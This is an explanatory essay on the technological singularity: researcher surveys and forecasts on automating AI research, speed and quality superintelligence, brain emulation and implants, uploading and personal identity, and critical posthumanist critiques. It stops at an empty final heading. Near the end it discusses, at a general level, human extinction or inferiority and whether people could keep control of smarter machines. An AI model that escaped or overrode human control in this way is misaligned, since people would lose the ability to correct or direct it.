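Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted the most detailed recent interviews on the subject, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

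Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, though 16 raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned a shortage of computing power. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, which they often expected to be harder for AI. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through small improvements, while academics more often expected to need a breakthrough.

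The sample was small and not random, so the results are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many researchers accept each one. Field and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds. One researcher suggested watching for AI that made AI researchers ten times as productive. Some Anthropic staff now report more than that, but the company's progress has only doubled, so a tenfold gain in productivity was not a good sign of an explosion.

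In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He is not predicting that such a system would be superintelligent or that progress would then explode. He thinks AI research mostly consists of making things bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI is already very good at such work.

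Clark also lists contrary evidence. On a test of improving small language models by further training, the best AI systems scored 25% to 28% as of April 2026, compared with 51% for versions trained by human researchers. He doubted that AI could yet invent radically new ideas, and found it mildly discouraging that nothing had surpassed a famous move the program AlphaGo made in a game of Go ten years earlier. The Riemann proof came later and weakens that doubt.

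Other forecasts of automated research are close to Clark's. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI completes research projects that take people months, and OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026) reports much later dates. The institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records.

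### Why the forecasts differ so much

Much of the gap arises because the two forecasts answer different questions. Clark's forecast is about one occupation, which is unusually easy to automate because the work happens on computers and often has clear measures of success. The panel was forecasting when AI would master every occupation, including the slowest to automate. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and AI has a 99% chance of mastering each one by some date. If those chances were independent, AI would have only a 37% chance of mastering all of them by then. Real occupations have a lot in common, so the effect is smaller, but requiring AI to master every occupation still makes the forecast date later.

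This can't explain the whole gap. If automated research led quickly to superintelligence, the other occupations should be automated within a few years, and a forecaster who agreed with Clark about 2028 would not say 2050. So the panel probably also expects AI research to take longer to automate, or expects its automation to have smaller effects.

People also see different evidence. Company staff use models that outsiders cannot, and the institute polled its panel in April and May, before the largest mathematical results. Even close observers can underestimate the pace of change. Mowshowitz recalls that METR's team had not expected much acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

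Insiders have biases too. Some interviewees told Field and colleagues that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which have investors to impress. Academics said that talk of an intelligence explosion could make a colleague look like a crackpot. For these reasons, neither group's average view deserves much trust, and it is better to look at what each person predicts and why.

### The record of dated predictions

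Some older predictions have now reached their dates.

| Author | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | More likely than not, someone builds an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 | Right about 2005, four years left |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The singularity comes in 2021 | Did not happen |
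| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI arrives in 2029 and the singularity in 2045 | Both dates still ahead |

Good's miss is the largest. Twenty-six years after his deadline, nobody has built the machine he predicted, although a forecast of "more likely than not" can fail without being unreasonable. Yudkowsky, who was a teenager when he made his prediction, also clearly missed, since people still did nearly all AI research in 2021.

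Vinge did better, partly because he gave a range of 25 years. He said only that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and it did not arrive before 2005. The harder part of his forecast, that it would arrive by 2030, has yet to be tested. If Clark is right about 2028, an AI system able to build its own successor would have about two years to produce one that met Vinge's description.

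Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 can also be tested soon, though people will argue about what "human-level" means. If it means one system that can do any mental task an ordinary person can, then learning to drive with 20 hours of practice, LeCun's example, would be a fair part of the test.

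## Kinds of beings that might exist afterwards

Writers on the singularity have imagined several kinds of beings that would far surpass humans, some built from scratch and some developed from people. Transhumanists, who think people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, often call such beings posthuman.

| Kind of being | Made of | How it would exceed people | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
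| Fast mind | Software with roughly human abilities | Does the same thinking in less time | The outside world stays slow |
| Better mind | Software with a superior design | Has ideas that people cannot have | Nobody knows how far quality can rise |
| Upload | A working copy of a particular brain | Runs faster, does not age, can have copies | Needs an extremely detailed brain scan |
| Merged person | A living brain linked to computers | Adds machine memory and skills | The capacity of the link |
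| Enhanced person | A biologically improved brain | Learns and reasons better | Slow neurons and slow generations |
| Collective mind | Many closely linked people or machines | Works on many things at once | Some tasks do not divide |

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that differs only in running faster. One example is his prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the captors. To the prisoner, one second outside would feel like eleven and a half days, and one week like about 19,000 years. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which seems a safe guess at that speed.

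Bostrom calls this kind of mind a speed superintelligence. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces his example of a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, this mind could order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before the cup landed. Bostrom thinks the fall would seem to last several hours, but a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter at that speed.

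The slowness of everything else would also handicap a fast mind. If a person took ten seconds to answer a question, a mind a million times faster would experience the wait as almost four months. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's notes on this part of Bostrom's book, suggests that such a mind might cope by living in a virtual world or by being very small.

A digital mind's size would limit its speed because signals take time to travel between its parts. By Bostrom's estimate, signals in a computer travel about two million times as fast as signals in a brain. If the delays, measured by the mind's own clock, were to be no longer than those in a human brain, a mind running at a million times human speed could be only about twice as wide as a brain. One that filled a data centre 300 metres across could run at only about a thousand times human speed.

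Vinge thought a mind's speed mattered less than its quality. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, but the mind would still be a dog's. He used "strong superhumanity" to mean a better mind, as if someone had rewired the dog's brain before speeding it up. He admitted it was hard to say what such a mind would be like.

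The example of a sped-up dog mind shows that speed cannot replace every missing ability, but it probably makes fast human minds look weaker than they would be. Dogs write nothing down, so each one starts from much the same place as the last. People build on earlier work, and the last thousand years of human thought produced calculus, vaccines and computers. A community of fast human minds could presumably do something similar, though a single one locked in a house might do much worse.

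Bostrom calls a better mind a "quality superintelligence". People recognise a face at once because the brain has powerful circuits for vision, but they reason slowly through most problems in science or engineering. He suggests that a digital mind could have dedicated software for those problems too, and might see the answers as easily as we see a face.

Bostrom's other category is collective superintelligence, many smaller minds working together. He thinks each of the three kinds could eventually create the others, so they differ more in what they can do directly than in what they can achieve in the end. But this holds only if the minds are clever enough to design a better one, which dogs would not be, however many there were and however fast they thought.

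Today's AI systems have some of each advantage. A language model can write perhaps a hundred times as fast as a person types, and the recent mathematical proofs contained ideas that people had missed. But more speed would not help much with the tasks these systems still can't do, since running them ten times as fast would mostly make them fail sooner.

### Copies of human brains

Moravec's *Mind Children* describes the best-known way of turning a person into a machine. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake. It scans the top layer of the brain, and a computer simulates that layer. The patient presses a button to switch between the real tissue and the simulation, and the surgeon adjusts the simulation until the patient notices no difference. Then the surgeon connects the simulation permanently, removes the tissue it replaces and starts on the next layer. By the end the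 skull is empty, the old body dies, and the mind runs on a computer that can control a new body. Moravec argued that the patient survives, because a person is a pattern and not the particular matter that carries it.

In a 1994 essay and later in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson explored what might happen if such copies became common. He calls a brain emulation an "em". Once a company has one good emulated engineer, it can make a million more for the price of the computers. Suppose a copy costs $10,000 a year to run and earns $50,000. Companies would keep adding copies, and competition would push the wage down towards $10,000. Hanson therefore expects most ems to work hard for little more than it costs to run them. He also expects nearly all of them to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people.

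Hanson guesses that a typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a person, and that the em economy would double every month or so. Output would then rise about 4,000-fold in a year, too fast for people to follow. But a typical em would experience each month as about 83 years, so for ems the economy would grow more slowly than ours does now, and they might find the pace of change ordinary.

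### How close anyone is to copying a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the inner workings that cause a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only matches the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If you asked it about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

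To make an emulation, researchers have to record a living brain's activity, map its wiring and combine the two in a working model. The table shows their progress, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All of it | Basic behaviour in a simulated body |
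| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All of it | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Single brain regions |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Every neuron, but with guessed wiring |

Recording is probably the harder problem. Researchers can take as long as they like to examine a dead brain, but they have to record a living brain's activity as it happens. Nobody has yet recorded even 90% of the neurons in any animal, including the worm, individually and at the same time.

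In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and feeds. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and Eon's contribution was to connect it to a simulated body.

Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains how little of Shiu's model comes from measurements. The brain map showed only which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. Software estimated from images which chemical each connection uses. The researchers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for each cell. Tests in live flies confirmed some of the model's predictions about feeding and contradicted others.

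Eon's head, Michael Andregg, claimed that the fly's behaviour was 91% accurate and that it was conscious in a limited way. Neuroscientists quoted in Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) replied that Eon's blog post did not contain enough information to check its claims. By September other people had connected fly-brain maps to video games, and Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The person who connected a virtual fly to Beat Saber, a music game, had said that the fly could play only one track and made little use of what it saw.

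The closest attempt at simulating a human brain is a 2024 model from Fudan University in China. It had all 86 billion neurons, but the researchers guessed the wiring from a scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of connections. On 14,000 graphics processors, it ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. It would have to run 1.2 million times faster to match the mind in the teacup example, which runs at 10,000 times human speed.

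Brain mapping is getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. An Asimov Press essay describes new methods that might map a mouse brain for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. If human neurons cost no more than that, mapping a human brain would cost roughly $120 billion. The essay predicts that a human brain will run on a computer within a few decades, though not within a few years.

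A less detailed project has also begun at Stanford University, where scientists will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scans cannot pick out single neurons, so even a very good "twin" would be a simulation rather than a copy of anybody.

### Brains with additions

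Kurzweil expects people to keep their brains and add to them. He thinks that in the 2030s microscopic robots will travel through the brain's blood vessels and connect its outer layers to computers elsewhere. The machine part of a person's thinking would then keep improving while the biological part stayed much the same. Eventually the machine part would do nearly all the thinking, so people would gradually become uploads without deciding to leave their brains.

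How far a person could merge with a computer depends on how much information the connection can carry. Vinge estimated in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would greatly help people disabled by strokes, and that a link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. He thought adding a fast new channel to the existing senses would be far harder. One possible approach was to have the electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was forming, which he suggested trying in animals.

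Current implants transmit data at less than Vinge's lower figure. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that several users of Neuralink's implant have controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, about as well as a healthy person does with a mouse. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's studies, and that in November 2026 American regulators allowed it to begin a more advanced trial with a limited number of patients.

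Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that one participant has used the implant to give orders to an AI agent. Anyone with a keyboard can do the same, so this is weak evidence that Kurzweil's merger has begun. So far the implants have only restored lost abilities.

Bostrom doubts that a faster link between brains and computers would make much difference. People already take in an enormous amount through their eyes, and they are limited by how quickly they can understand it. A device that put understanding straight into a brain would have to translate between the computer's way of storing ideas and that particular brain's. Bostrom thinks building such a device would be about as hard as building human-level AI, which could do the thinking instead.

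Biologists might instead improve the brain itself. Bostrom estimates that choosing the more promising of two embryos could add about 4 IQ points to the resulting child, and choosing the best of a thousand about 24. American companies were selling predictions of embryos' intelligence by 2025, but his figures assume much better predictions than anyone can make now. Even a gain of 24 points would usually leave the child within the existing human range. To go beyond it, people would have to repeat the selection over several generations, or do so in the laboratory by making eggs and sperm from embryonic cells. The resulting brains would still have slow neurons and have to fit inside a skull.

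Vinge had hoped that improving people would be safer than building machines, but he could not convince himself. One reader of his draft warned that improving people would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge also thought that people have inherited a taste for deadly competition, which a machine built from scratch might lack.

### Minds made of many minds

In 1993 Vinge thought the internet might bring about the singularity before anything else did. He believed the computer systems of the time would have been too complex to keep running without the advice administrators gave one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. He called this exchange a "group mind", and suggested that people who design software for teams should think of the whole team as a single organism.

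Companies and scientific communities can already do things that no individual can. In his early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom argued that they still do not count as superintelligences, because one person easily beats them at many tasks. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Under his later definition of collective superintelligence, a group would have to far outperform any existing group or individual across many fields.

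Adding members to a group does not always help. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, where someone who thought ten times as fast might take a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people would be only slightly faster than one. In the discussion under the notes, one commenter estimated that the number of important advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A better-organised group of minds could discover much more if poor organisation is the cause, but it would face the same difficulty as everyone else if the easy discoveries are gone.

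Machines might organise themselves better because they could exchange more than words. Speech carries roughly 40 bits per second. If the contents of a mind took up a million billion bits, passing them on by talking would take about 800,000 years, but sending them over a link that carried a trillion bits per second would take less than 17 minutes. At that speed, telling a colleague everything you know is not very different from becoming the same person. This is why Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink as a problem required.

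AI developers already copy their systems at will and can merge them in a simple way. They train copies of a model on thousands of processors at once, each on different data, and keep combining what the copies learn. This works well partly because the copies never become very different from each other. Combining two systems that have learned separately for a long time is much harder, and nobody knows how to combine two people's minds.

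### Whether an upload would be conscious

If somebody copied your brain into a computer, the copy might not be conscious. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his paper on the singularity, Chalmers (2014) describes two camps. Some philosophers believe that only living things can be conscious. Others, called functionalists, believe that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so silicon parts would do as well as neurons if they were organised in the same way. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. Nobody understands how silicon could be conscious, but the same is true of neurons.

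In his main argument, Chalmers imagines a surgeon who replaces a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The patient behaves normally throughout and reports no change. If the finished machine is not conscious, the patient's consciousness must have disappeared either suddenly or gradually. In the sudden case, replacing a single neuron would end a full mental life. In the gradual case, the patient might lose all experience of colour and still sincerely insist that everything looked normal. Chalmers finds both ideas very hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would remain.

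Searle imagined a worse result, in which the patient goes blind but hears their own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would have to occur somewhere in the brain, and every part of the brain is doing just what it did before. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks thoughts depend on what the brain does. But such an experiment couldn't settle the matter, because the patient would give the same report whether Chalmers was right or wrong.

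Another common objection is that a simulated storm does not make anything wet. Chalmers points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. He thinks consciousness is more like being a computer than like being wet, because it depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Even if he is right, a copy has to reproduce the brain's workings accurately enough to be conscious. A model that gives every neuron the same threshold, like Shiu's fly brain model, is much less accurate than the perfect replacement parts in his argument.

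### Whether it would be the same person

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the one who was uploaded. A twin who matched you molecule for molecule would have the same kind of experiences as you, but if someone killed you, you would not survive just because your twin did.

Chalmers gives an argument on each side. Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and runs an upload. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave. Most people would probably say that BioDave is still Dave and should keep Dave's house and friends, while DigiDave is only a copy. But DigiDave would be exactly the same if the scan had destroyed Dave's brain. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could make him Dave.

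Some philosophers think Dave lives on as whoever continues him most closely, which means DigiDave, the upload, if BioDave, the biological original, is gone. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers thinks optimists about uploading have a better answer, which he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. When one person splits into two, neither is strictly identical to the original, but the original survives in both in the way that matters, though this doesn't settle which of them would own the original's property.

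The argument for survival again relies on gradual replacement. This time the surgeon replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, which means replacing more than 300 neurons every second. Dave surely survives the first month, and if he survives every month, he survives the whole process. One could object that survival comes in degrees. If each operation preserved 99% of what makes him Dave, for example, only about 37% would remain at the end. But our bodies also replace most of the matter in our brains over the years, and few people think this gradually kills them.

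If Dave can survive a replacement that takes eight years, he can probably survive one that takes eight hours or eight minutes. By the same reasoning, he could probably survive having his whole brain replaced in an instant. Pessimists can reply that the stages in between are essential. If you replace a ship's planks one by one, it arguably remains the same ship, but if you build a replica out of new planks, you have two ships.

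Chalmers is fairly confident that people could survive gradual uploading, and he would choose it himself if the alternative was to fall ever further behind. He leans towards thinking that they could survive instant destructive uploading too, but he would hesitate to try it. Other philosophers are divided over a similar case, a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an exact copy from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% leaned towards thinking that a person would survive this, and 31% leaned towards calling it death.

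Unfortunately for anyone who shares his caution, the methods that can map every connection in a brain begin by slicing up a dead one, and nothing like Moravec's surgeon exists yet. People who die before that changes can have their brains frozen, which *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) includes among the ways technologists hope to cheat death. Nobody knows whether a frozen brain keeps enough information to rebuild the person.

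Chalmers also considers whether a superintelligence might reconstruct people who leave no brain behind, using videos, letters and other people's memories. The diary example is a reason to doubt this, because such records contain far less information than a brain. A reconstructed Einstein might be very like the original and still be wrong about most of what Einstein privately remembered.

### Whether the same person could last for ever

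A person who survived uploading might still turn into someone else later. Vinge thought a mind would have to keep growing or it would start repeating itself after a few thousand years. An upload running at a million times human speed would reach that point in a day or two unless it slowed down.

Chalmers thinks people could survive even a complete redesign of their minds, as long as it happened one part at a time and each stage followed naturally from the one before. This does not quite answer Vinge, who agreed that the later mind would contain everything the original had been but doubted that it would care about its former self. If a mind doubled in size every century, the original would make up less than a thousandth of it after a thousand years.

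Similarly, adults remember almost nothing of being two and want quite different things now, but they don't think of the two-year-old they once were as dead. So growth need not be a kind of death. But most people who hope to live for ever want to keep enjoying the things they love now, and growth might take those away.

### What would happen to everyone else

Many people would not want to change, or would not get the chance. Chalmers sees four possible places for humanity in a world with machines far more intelligent than people:

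- **Extinction.** People die out.
- **Isolation.** People survive but have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world.
- **Inferiority.** People and machines share a world, but people are the lesser beings in it.
- **Integration.** People become superintelligent themselves, by improving their brains or by uploading and then improving the upload.

Chalmers prefers integration. He thinks isolation would cut people off from progress, and that inferiority would make their lives much less significant even if the machines cared about human happiness above all else. Inferiority might also be unworkable, because the machines would be so much faster. He expects that anyone who wants to keep up will eventually have to give up their biological brain entirely, as Kurzweil's merged people would.

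Some people would not consider inferiority so bad. Many people today are happy without being the best in the world at anything. In Hanson's em economy, ordinary people could live comfortably on their investments as long as the ems respected their property. But like retired people today, they would depend on the goodwill of whoever does the work, and as they understood less of the economy, they would find it hard to notice if they were losing their share.

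Chalmers's list omits the possibility that people stay in charge of machines more intelligent than themselves, an outcome many AI companies say they want. Vinge thought this was impossible, writing that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. The comparison is not quite fair, since rabbits did not design us or choose what we want. Much would depend on how well people designed the machines and chose their goals.

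Superintelligent machines would probably arrive before people could integrate with them. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, while a human emulation is probably decades away and brain implants are slower than speech. People could then join the machines only if the machines, or whoever controlled them, were willing to help.

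## Two meanings of "posthuman" and how critics use them

Transhumanists would call uploads, merged people and enhanced people posthuman because such beings could do far more than we can. Many scholars of literature, film and philosophy use the word for a change that needs no new technology. They belong to a school called critical posthumanism, which rejects the idea that a human being is a separate, self-governing mind that owns a body and ranks above animals and machines.

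In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, the literary theorist Stefan Herbrechter (2026) traces the confusion to the word "posthumanism" itself. It can mean talk about posthumans, the beings who might come after us, or thought that comes after humanism, the tradition that puts the rational, independent human at the centre. Critical posthumanists use the word in the second sense.

Suppose a woman has a brain implant and thinks of it as a tool that her private mind uses. She has taken a step towards being posthuman, but only in the transhumanist sense. Her neighbour has no implant, but believes that her own thinking takes place partly in her notebooks, her phone and her conversations with friends. Critical posthumanists would consider the neighbour more posthuman.

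Transhumanism and posthumanism both arose in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and both deny that human nature is fixed. But the philosopher Francesca Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, calls transhumanism "ultra-humanism" because it takes the Enlightenment's faith in reason and progress further. She objects that this faith has a bad history, in which Western thinkers ranked people above animals and then against one another, and slave owners bought and sold human beings as property. She thinks anyone who proposes to improve "the human" should first ask who has been left out of that category.

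### Haraway's cyborg

Much of critical posthumanism goes back to an essay that Donna Haraway, who trained as a biologist, first published in 1985. A cyborg is a hybrid of organism and machine, and in the reprinted text, *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 1991), she says that we are all cyborgs already. She argues that three boundaries had broken down by the late twentieth century:

1. Between people and animals, since neither language, tool use nor social behaviour convincingly separates them any longer.
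2. Between organisms and machines. "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert."
3. Between the physical and the non-physical, since the most powerful machines had become tiny, portable and almost invisible.

Haraway cares about these boundaries because people have used them to justify power. She lists pairs such as mind and body, culture and nature, male and female, and maker and made, in which people have treated one side as the master and the other as raw material. If nobody can say where one side ends and the other begins, it is harder to claim that one has a natural right to rule the other.

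She also looks at who makes the machines. Women from villages in Southeast Asia were assembling electronics for Japanese and American companies, even though engineers may think of computers as clean and weightless. Haraway counts these women as cyborgs too. She admits that the cyborg came out of militarism and capitalism, but hopes it will not stay loyal to them.

That hope looks doubtful forty years later. A warehouse worker who takes every instruction from a headset is a hybrid of person and machine, and the employer gets most of the benefit. Herbrechter similarly complains that companies were happy to sell mixed identities as lifestyles while the gap between rich and poor grew. Haraway called her essay an "ironic political myth", so it is unfair to judge it as a forecast. But these examples do show that blurring a boundary is not enough to make anyone freer.

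### How information lost its body

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who also has a degree in chemistry, began her best-known book after reading Moravec's proposal to move a human mind into a computer. It struck her as a nightmare, and she wanted to know how intelligent people had come to believe that a mind could leave its body unchanged. Hayles (1999), in *How We Became Posthuman*, finds four assumptions behind what she calls the posthuman view:

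1. The pattern of information in a living thing matters more than the material that carries it, so having a biological body is an accident of history.
2. Consciousness is a minor part of what goes on in us, though Western thinkers have long treated it as the core of a person.
3. The body is the first artificial limb we learn to use, so adding or replacing parts only continues what we have always done.
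4. A human being can be joined smoothly to intelligent machines, because there is no essential difference between them.

She is reporting these assumptions, and she doesn't accept them all. Her main quarrel is with the first, which she traces to the mathematician Claude Shannon. In 1948 Shannon defined the information in a message by how unlikely the message was. In bits, it is

information = −log₂ p

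where p is the probability of that message. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, p is one half and the answer "yes" carries one bit. This is true whether the question was "Would you like some tea?" or "Will you marry me?"

Donald MacKay, a British researcher, instead defined information as the change a message makes in the receiver's mind. By that measure the two answers are very different. But nobody could measure such a change, and engineers could easily use Shannon's formula, so Shannon's definition prevailed. Shannon often warned that his definition was meant only for certain technical problems. Hayles argues that others ignored the warning and came to imagine information as a fluid that could pour from a brain into a computer without losing anything.

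She replies that information always exists in some material, such as ink, a disk or a brain. The human body has also been shaped by a long evolution that intelligent machines don't share, and that history affects how people think and act. So she thinks there is a limit to how smoothly people and machines can merge.

Hayles does not want to bring back the old picture of the self. She takes it from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who described an individual who owns himself and owes nothing to society for his abilities. She thinks that picture fit, at best, a few people with enough money and leisure to see themselves that way.

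She proposes instead that thinking happens across groups of people and things. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on a navy ship whose steering system suddenly failed. The crew had to work out their position with charts and pocket calculators, and together they settled into a good method before any one of them had realised what it was.

This affects the idea that people might lose control to machines. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people must never hand over judgement to computers. Hayles answers that the conscious individual was never really in charge. She may be right about individuals, but Hutchins's crew could still change course together, and they would lose that ability if the ship stopped responding to them. Her argument is a reason to think of control as something groups have, but it does not make losing it harmless.

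### Animals, and people who never counted

Cary Wolfe, another literary theorist, agrees with Hayles about bodies. In the introduction to his book *What Is Posthumanism?*, Wolfe (2010) calls his view "not posthuman but rather posthumanist". According to a review by Sacasas, *Cary Wolfe, What is Posthumanism?*, Wolfe thinks Hayles still writes history in a humanist way. His main subject is the line between people and animals, which philosophers have usually drawn at language. Wolfe argues that many living things make sense of their surroundings without language.

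Wolfe also criticises people who defend animals. The philosophers Peter Singer and Martha Nussbaum want to give animals moral standing, but he thinks they do so using standards that people first created for themselves. He finds the same problem in the work of the artist Sue Coe, who paints slaughterhouse animals with faces that seem to beg for recognition, so that the viewer pities them because they look back as a person would.

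This criticism seems too harsh on Singer, because his test is whether a being can suffer, and many animals that don't resemble us pass it. It applies better to stories in which a robot earns its freedom by learning to cry.

According to Herbrechter, the philosopher Rosi Braidotti sees the posthuman as more than a figure of speech. In her view, people whom humanists never treated as fully human may already be posthuman, without any technology. Herbrechter himself prefers to treat posthumans as fictional figures that people use to argue about what it means to be human.

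### Whether singularity writers keep the old self

Critics object that writers like Moravec get rid of the body and keep everything else. Moravec's patient chooses the operation, comes through it as the same "you", and owns a better machine. Hayles says this adds immortality to the privileges of the old self-governing individual.

Hayles extends the charge to transhumanists in general in a later Metanexus essay, *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*. She quotes Max More, who calls death "the greatest evil" because it destroys the individual even if intelligent life as a whole goes on. She also quotes Bostrom, who wants treatments for ageing to be widely available, and she complains that he does not consider their effects on population growth or on the young people who support the old.

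There is good evidence that some transhumanists think this way. In *Contested Culture*, the designer and transhumanist Vita-More (2013) lists preserving one's autonomy alongside life extension among the issues raised by changing the body. Bostrom openly traces the movement to humanism. According to Sacasas, Bostrom's history of transhumanist thought includes Pico della Mirandola, who thought human dignity lay in shaping our own nature, and Francis Bacon, who wanted science to master the natural world. Bostrom counts this ancestry in transhumanism's favour. The critics have shown where the idea came from, but even a bad history would not make it false.

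Transhumanists have a stronger reply in the view that a person is a pattern. Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist" and compares a person to the shape that water makes as it flows past rocks, which stays the same while the water changes. Patternists can accept Hayles's point that information always needs a material, because an upload would run on computers that take up space, use electricity and break down. To refute them, she would have to show that changing the material must change the mind, and her history of Shannon's formula doesn't show that. Chalmers's argument for conscious uploads depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, not on the formula.

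The philosopher Russell Blackford replied more bluntly on the website of IEET, an institute sympathetic to transhumanism. He shares Hayles's doubts about uploading, but thinks she never proved her case and didn't know the philosophy of mind well enough. He also objects that she treats all transhumanists as alike, when many are socialists or social democrats and they often discuss who would get new technologies. Ferrando's own survey supports him on this point, since it includes a democratic branch of transhumanism that calls for equal access.

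The pattern view can also undermine the old idea of the self more than the critics do. Parfit thought a person is nothing more than a body and a series of connected experiences, and that survival can be a matter of degree. If one person can become two, it makes little sense to speak of a single owner who stays the same throughout. Vinge went further and expected superhuman minds to merge until the idea of a lasting self disappeared. The critics' charge is fair to Moravec's story and to More, but wrong about Vinge.

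Hayles's point about bodies still matters. If hormones, hunger and touch shape a person's thoughts, copying the brain alone might reproduce the person poorly. Chalmers would therefore simulate the body as well. Some philosophers, such as Eric Olson, would go further than Hayles and say that each of us is a living animal, so even a perfect upload would be somebody else.

This dispute is about whether the people who hope to live through a singularity as posthumans would get what they want. It doesn't settle whether a singularity will happen, because machines could design better machines even if no human survived uploading.

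### The singularity as a religious hope

Herbrechter says that transhumanists want to become technological "angels", and connects them with a long Christian tradition of hating the body. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had made this comparison more fully in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both describe the present world as badly flawed and people as feeling trapped in it. Both also predict that a new world is coming soon, and that those who enter it will have purified bodies that do not die.

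The resemblance to religious salvation is real. In Moravec's story the old body dies and the mind gets a new one, and Chalmers considers whether a superintelligence could reconstruct the dead. Haraway, by contrast, deliberately placed her cyborg "outside salvation history", since it was never innocent and so has no paradise to return to.

But a resemblance to religion is weak evidence that a prediction is false. A nuclear war would look much like biblical accounts of the world ending in fire, and it could still happen. Bostrom's history begins with Gilgamesh, the hero of an ancient epic who sought eternal life, so transhumanists can agree that their hope is very old. They would add that doctors have already fulfilled part of it. People once prayed for protection from smallpox, and vaccination has since wiped it out.

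Geraci's comparison is more useful as a warning about motives. Someone who longs for a new world may accept poor evidence that it is near, especially if they expect it within their own lifetime. One way to check is to ask what would change their mind. Vinge passes this test quite well, since he described the signs that would show he was wrong. Kurzweil's writing fits Geraci's pattern much better, but his hopes don't affect whether his figures on the price of computing are correct.

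### What critics ask about a fictional machine

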